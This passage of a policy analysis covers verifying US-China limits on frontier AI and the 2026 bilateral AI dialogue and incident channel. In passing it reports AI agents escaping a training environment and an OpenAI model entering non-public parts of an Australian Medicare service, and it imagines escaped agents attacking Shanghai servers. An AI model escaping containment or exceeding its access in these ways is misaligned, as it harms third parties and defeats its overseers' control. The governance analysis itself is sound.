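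Electricity use offers a second check. An H100 chip, including its share of the building's other power use, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 30,000 of them would need about 42 megawatts. China generates more than 1,000 gigawatts on average, so a site of that size would not show up in national statistics. Analysts could look for its cooling equipment and power lines in satellite images, but its builders could hide it beside an aluminium smelter or run it on its own generators. Power use also reveals very little about what the chips are doing, since a data centre answering students' questions can use as much electricity as one training a forbidden model.

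### Checking from inside

Inspectors in a data centre could compare the chips' serial numbers with the owner's declaration and examine the cables between the chips. Training needs faster links than answering users does, so a data centre with slow links could still be useful for that work but poor at training. This check is weaker for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of that training generating answers, as it does for ordinary customers.

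Checking a training run takes more access. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with a record of the data used between them. An inspector would choose some of these intervals at random, repeat the training, and see whether the results matched. If 5 percent of the records were false, an inspector who repeated 50 intervals would have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.95^50). This would catch a company that lied about a declared run, but not one that trained a model on undeclared chips.

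The inspector would also handle the company's most valuable secrets. One solution is to repeat the training on a sealed machine that reveals only whether the results match. Neither government would accept a machine that the other had built alone, so they would have to design it together or be able to examine every part. The AI Futures Project expects that it will take one or two years to develop the technology for checks that do not depend on trust. The technology will not be ready if the two countries wait for a crisis before they start work on it.

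Amodei's evaluators could see things that no hardware inspection would reveal, such as how far agents had taken over a company's research. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. One of them, METR, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was able to disclose the removal.

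An American regulator with legal powers might be able to see the missing evidence, but the Chinese government could not, and it would have little reason to trust an American organisation's account. Evaluators are therefore a promising way to check an agreement between American companies, but they could help check a treaty with China only if each government trusted some of the people inside the other country's laboratories.

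### What China would give up and gain

Beijing would have to let foreigners count its chips and inspect its data centres, perhaps including some that serve the armed forces. It would also have to reveal how many chips Huawei makes and how many American chips smugglers have brought in. Chinese companies would have to stop publishing the weights of models above the limit, because inspectors could not track the copies. That would be a significant sacrifice for companies that win users by publishing their models, and for a government that recently renewed its support for open-source AI.

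But a limit set at the American frontier would do China little harm at first. American companies would reach it about half a year before Chinese ones, which could catch up while the American companies waited. The limit would not much affect the Chinese government's plans for hospitals and factories, most of which can use existing models. China would also have less reason to fear that an American company was about to build something that would give Washington a decisive military advantage.

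Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks these benefits are the problem. Plan A would give China access to American algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, all of which Washington would probably refuse to grant. Beijing, however, would regard a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment, and better inspections cannot settle that disagreement about who should be ahead.

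This is the hardest objection to Plan A. Amodei's version would find support in Washington more easily, because he wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls. It offers Beijing less, since China would accept inspections and remain short of chips. A smaller first deal might avoid the problem. Each side could declare its largest data centres and let the other check a few of them. This would test the inspection methods without changing either country's position much. Another approach is to begin with allies and leave agreements with adversaries until the last phase, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes. By then Washington would have a working system to show Beijing, but Beijing might see it as a bloc organised against China.

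Chinese scientists have supported limits in principle. At a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval and help. That is close to Amodei's speed limit on self-improvement. But Chinese companies are planning to build more powerful AI. Roussel and colleagues cite a plan from Eddie Wu of Alibaba to invest over $53 billion as the company works toward superintelligence. Wu might still accept a limit that also applied to OpenAI, as Altman says he would accept one that applied to his rivals, but neither man's willingness would mean much until a government asked him to sign an agreement.

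### Whether limits protect the leaders

Critics suspect that companies want limits now because they are ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. OpenAI's timing raises the same suspicion. Pachocki called for "extreme caution" three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

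A limit on the most capable models would not obviously help the leading companies, though, because it would stop them first and let followers catch up. The risk of shielding them from competition is greater if the rules require small companies to run expensive tests, or if the leaders use safety meetings to divide up the market. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. There is also some evidence that the companies are sincere. According to Constantin, OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment. The company says this came "at a real competitive cost".

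Karpf accepts that Amodei's fears may be genuine, but he objects mainly to letting the industry regulate itself. A regulator that set the threshold and chose the evaluators would largely answer that objection. Customers would keep most of the benefits of competition, since Chinese and American companies could still undercut each other on every model below the limit.

### Cheating and better algorithms

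China might break an agreement, as many people warn, if its leaders thought they could win by doing so. But the calculation about hidden chips suggests that small-scale cheating would gain little at first. Beijing has the same worry about the United States, whose companies keep their strongest models private for months. Verification has to detect large violations, though not every violation, early enough for the other side to respond before it has lost much ground.

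Progress in algorithms is a more serious problem for limits based on chips. If training methods became three times as efficient in a year, the 30,000 hidden chips that once needed more than two and a half years to train a certain model would need less than 11 months. AI that does more of the research could speed up these improvements, so limits on computing power would weaken fastest when people most wanted them.

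Governments could lower the limit every year, but it would eventually affect universities and ordinary businesses. Scher and colleagues would also restrict dangerous research. Research is much harder to observe than a data centre, and restricting it would trouble people who value academic freedom. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, two of whom are behind OpenAI's new proposal, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work.

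The AI Futures Project assumes it will take about ten years before anyone can build useful amounts of computing power that others cannot track. That could be optimistic, especially if researchers find an approach that needs few chips, as some of China's state laboratories hope to do. Limits on chips are best seen as a way to gain several years. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used them well.

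### Getting ahead first

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should secure a healthy lead over China, then use part of it to work on safety. This would require neither China's agreement nor inspections of Chinese data centres. Anthropic's paper *2028* also argues that a lead would let democracies shape the rules for AI. A lead could also help in negotiations, because China would have more to gain from an agreement that stopped the United States from moving further ahead.

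The argument against a pause is strongest when only one country would stop. Roussel and colleagues quote a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". An agreement binding both countries would avoid this if each could check that the other was complying.

Amodei wants one or two years, but the American lead is about six months. A pause that used up the whole lead would provide at most half the time he wants and let China catch up. A longer lead would help, but more than four years of chip controls have not produced one. Speeding up American development to extend the lead could also cancel out the time gained, because the United States would reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

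No single company controls the American lead either. Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly level, so if Anthropic stopped for six months, OpenAI would pass it long before DeepSeek did. The United States could use its lead to work on safety only if its companies agreed to slow down together or the government made them. Aschenbrenner's strategy therefore needs a measure, a threshold and some way to check compliance inside the United States, which is most of what Amodei has proposed. The two plans could start with the same steps and differ later over whether to approach Beijing before or after America had extended its lead.

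### Public opinion

Americans support the general idea of delaying more advanced AI. In polling by the Future of Life Institute, 64 percent agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for such a rule, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding, according to Roussel and colleagues. In 2023 about 60 percent backed the institute's call for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and in a YouGov poll 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction.

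People can easily say they support waiting until AI is safe when nobody mentions the drawbacks. Some would probably change their minds if they heard that China would continue, or that new medicines would arrive later. Pollsters would learn more by asking Americans whether they would accept a specific deal, with inspections on both sides and some loss of the American lead.

These polls don't show what people in China think. Similar polls there would be harder to interpret, because people may hesitate to tell a stranger that they oppose a technology the government promotes. Beijing can also ignore public opinion more easily than Congress can.

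## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans. They have never agreed to limit what either may build with AI. Their agreements are political promises without inspections or penalties, and either government could abandon them without breaking a treaty.

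### Geneva and Lima

In November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold formal talks on AI between their governments, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), published by America's Sandia National Laboratories, calls the results modest. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides made no commitments, issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round while Biden was president.

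The two countries cooperated more at the United Nations that year. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop the technology. Neither General Assembly resolution is binding.

The most specific commitment came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi's agreement was notable because Beijing had suspended nuclear arms talks four months earlier over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

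The Lima statement requires little change from either country, since neither had announced a plan to let software launch its missiles. It also covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries can still use AI to analyse satellite images, look for signs of an attack and suggest targets. A president could order a launch because an AI system mistakenly detected incoming missiles and still comply with the statement.

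### From Beijing to Washington in 2026

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House made no formal announcement at first, although Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent more or less confirmed the agreement in interviews, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

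Bessent was to lead the American side of the AI talks. He already ran the trade talks with China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the two added AI to them. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported that Paul Triolo expected the first meeting to settle only basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Bessent and He Lifeng met on 20 September at the headquarters of the bank JPMorgan Chase, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported that Bessent proposed a system of alerts about AI incidents and kept chip controls out of the discussion.

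China's commerce ministry later described this as the two countries' first AI dialogue, held under their "economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The arrangement helps because Bessent and He know each other and meet often. But it makes AI safety depend on the trade relationship, so a quarrel over tariffs could stop the AI talks too. Finance and trade officials also need a lot of outside help to discuss how a model might escape its developer's control.

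Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The American one is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese one, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh, between drug enforcement and the loan of two pandas to Atlanta's zoo. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages on AI together, and they differ in several places:

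| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Topics | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

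The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless as long as "super intelligence" means AI in general, which is how the Trump administration uses it. But if a future American official took it to mean only AI far more capable than people, the incident channel might not apply to any system that exists today.

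The difference over status matters little, because the first round had already taken place. The difference over dates matters slightly more, because the American wording would have allowed a meeting in October, while the Chinese wording fixed the month. The two governments differed more on other subjects. Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reports that China's readout of the visit mentioned Taiwan and the American fact sheet did not.

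The September agreement therefore required one more meeting and a channel with no opening date. The foreign ministry added that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". CBS News reported that both governments had confirmed this work would speed up. The memorandum could help if a faulty intelligence report led an American ship to pursue a Chinese one, though it is not specifically about AI.

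### The round due in November

It is unclear whether the next round took place on time. Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in November that the dialogue was meant to protect both countries and prevent misunderstandings, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had announced a date. A week later, in a column for Caixin, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2026) still described the dialogue as set for November.

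The new US-China Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced it within a week. The ministry would probably also have mentioned a formal round of AI talks if one had taken place by then. Officials could have met privately or in the last days of the month. If they did not, the two governments missed the only deadline in their agreement, though a delay of a few weeks would do little harm if it gave them time to prepare.

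The Americans seem to want a fairly ambitious agenda. According to EconoTimes, Bessent expected to discuss checks on advanced systems before their release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary listed neither. Abiri also wants the governments to discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, because an incident channel only helps after something has gone wrong. He thinks American policy is an obstacle. An administration that campaigns against AI regulation at home would find it awkward to promise Beijing compulsory tests.

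### Shenzhen and humans in military decisions

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. It was their third meeting of the year and a friendly one. Xi spoke of managing differences, and Trump said the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The disputes over chips remained unresolved, and Washington's new rule on rented computing had come three days earlier.

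The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" and that no major operation should be launched without a human.

This promise has a much weaker basis than the dialogue and the channel, which both governments put in writing. It rests on Bessent's account of a private conversation. According to Caixin's headline, Xi said the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. That is compatible with Bessent's account, but it is a general principle with no mention of armed forces.

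Bessent's own descriptions also differ on whether humans must be involved in "any" military decision or only in "major" actions. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. The first rule would forbid this, while the second would allow it. The word "involved" is just as vague, since it could mean that an officer approves every target, or that an officer approves an operation in the morning and lets drones choose targets all day. The United States could probably accept the looser version without changing anything, since a 2012 Pentagon directive already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

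If Beijing confirms Bessent's account, the agreement would extend the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to conventional war, where AI is already in use. The governments would need to define "major action" and specify what the human has to do. Compliance would be very hard to check, because a drone that waits for an officer's approval looks the same as one that does not. Even without checks, the agreement would be of some use, since each government could raise it in its own military planning and complain when the other side's exercises seemed to break it.

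Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the wider competition. In the same interview, he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company's AI agents escape during a test and start breaking into servers in Shanghai. Chinese defenders see an attack from American addresses, and they cannot easily tell an accident from a military operation. A working channel would involve several steps:

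1. The company notices the escape and tells the American government.
2. American officials decide that the incident is serious enough to report.
3. They contact a designated office in Beijing, explain what the agents are doing, and list the machines they are using.
4. The Chinese office confirms that it has the message and passes the list to people who can block those machines.
5. Both offices exchange updates until the agents have been stopped.

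Neither government has yet published the arrangements for any of these steps. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bessent's September proposal covered incidents that threaten national security, but the White House fact sheet did not define an incident. It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

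Washington cannot warn Beijing about an AI incident that a company has not noticed or reported. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. The Australian government did not learn of this until September, the magazine Information Age reported. Domestic law can help. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Even 24 hours would be slow for agents that spread through a network in an afternoon.

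The message also has to be believable, because a government that was attacking deliberately could claim that its software had escaped. The list of machines helps because the recipient can block them and see whether the attack stops. An honest sender loses little by providing a complete list, while an attacker would be giving up its operation. An honest sender might still hesitate, since the details could reveal how a secret model works or which flaws it can exploit.

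Bessent described a channel for incidents involving a country's own models. Such a channel suits closed models but not open-weight ones. For example, if criminals in a third country attacked American hospitals with a copy of GLM-5.3, the Chinese government might know less about the attack than the hospitals did.

### A hotline that helped and one that failed

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which one letter from Khrushchev took about 12 hours to arrive and be decoded. The hotline was a text link between teleprinters, though it is popularly remembered as a "red telephone". It proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, and American carriers sent aircraft towards it while Soviet ships watched. President Johnson used the hotline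 to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes had been sent to help the ship, not to join the war. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message on to Egypt's president.

The hotline worked in 1967 because both leaders answered quickly and wanted to stay out of the fighting. Johnson also learned fairly soon what had happened to his ship, but a government whose companies have lost control of an AI model may not find out what happened as quickly.

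The American and Chinese defence ministries agreed to set up their own phone line in 2008. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but Beijing refused the call, later saying that the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The equipment worked, but Beijing thought that talking would reward bad behaviour.

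An AI incident is most dangerous when relations are already bad, which is also when Beijing has been least willing to answer calls. The two governments could reduce this problem by having technical staff run the channel, routinely answer every message, and send test messages every week. Ministers would then not have to decide during a crisis whether to take a call.

The Soviet case also offers a model for deciding when to use a channel. In a 1971 agreement, Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other immediately if their missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if an accidental or unexplained incident might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States and China lack such shared criteria for AI, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A "flash war" between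 automated systems would probably move too fast for any such message. A channel would be more useful in an event like the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted a week.

### What unofficial talks have contributed

Scholars, scientists and former officials from both countries have met throughout this period, even when their governments were barely speaking. Brookings and Tsinghua University have discussed AI and national security since 2019. The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 went further than either government by opposing AI that improves itself without human approval. Participants in such meetings can try out ideas without committing their governments to them. Some had argued for human control of nuclear weapons before the Lima statement, although it is hard to know whether they influenced either president.

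They may be most useful now in filling the gaps in the September agreement. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, draws on conversations with participants in unofficial dialogues and people close to the Chinese negotiators. It reports that the negotiators were short of time in September and planned to take up specific problems in November. It suggests that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do if somebody fails to report one.

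Those suggestions are stricter than anything either government has published, and they closely match the gaps LaRoche identifies. Because an account of this kind seldom departs far from official thinking, the suggestions are some evidence that Beijing would consider detailed rules, though they don't commit it to any. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, also told the account he thinks his state could build trust with China first if Washington is slow. California can compare reporting rules with Chinese regulators, but it cannot speak for the American armed forces.

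Experts at a Brookings discussion in October also considered practical ways to run the dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Kyle Chan has suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but has warned that distrust could delay even these.

### Global rules

The two governments disagree much more about rules for the rest of the world. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, responded to the September agreement by warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The United States has asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI. Guo Jiakun, asked by a reporter whether talks with Washington were a sufficient framework for the world, said the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain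 exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). In Shenzhen, Xi again called for closer cooperation on AI.

In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang also proposed a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely home. The proposal responds to a real demand from governments for capacity-building, meaning help with developing and using AI. In more than 1,500 written submissions made before a UN meeting on AI in the summer of 2026, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first (Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*). China can offer such help cheaply because its companies already publish their models. The United States took part in the UN meeting only at working level.

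Beijing has plenty to gain from a new AI organisation in Shanghai. A government that trains its officials on Chinese models is more likely to buy Chinese computing power later, and a host country has influence over an organisation's staff and agenda. China's 2023 governance proposal also opposed "technological monopolies" and "unilateral coercive measures", terms Beijing uses for American chip controls, so signing up to Chinese principles can mean taking China's side in that dispute. The new organisation is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the UN should be the main channel. It would look more like a safety body, and less like a way to win customers, if Chinese developers had to report their own incidents to it and other members could outvote China.

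American motives deserve the same suspicion. The leading AI companies, which would have the most to lose from worldwide limits, are American. Washington also objects to global control while using its power over chips to decide what data centres in Malaysia or Brazil may do for Chinese customers. A more principled American argument is that a global body in which authoritarian governments had a large say might accept censorship, which Chinese rules already require, as a form of safety. This is a good reason to be careful about rules on what models may output, but a poor reason to refuse common rules on reporting escaped agents, because such reporting has nothing to do with censorship.

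A channel between Washington and Beijing would also leave out most of the countries that an incident could affect. Australia, for example, would have no right to a warning under it.

### The G20 summit in Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade will be urgent, because they still have to complete $30 billion of tariff reductions and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Any progress on AI will probably come from the two leaders' meeting, since the United States, as host, has asked the G20 to stay out of AI governance. They could confirm in writing what Bessent said about military decisions and name the offices that will send and receive incident warnings.
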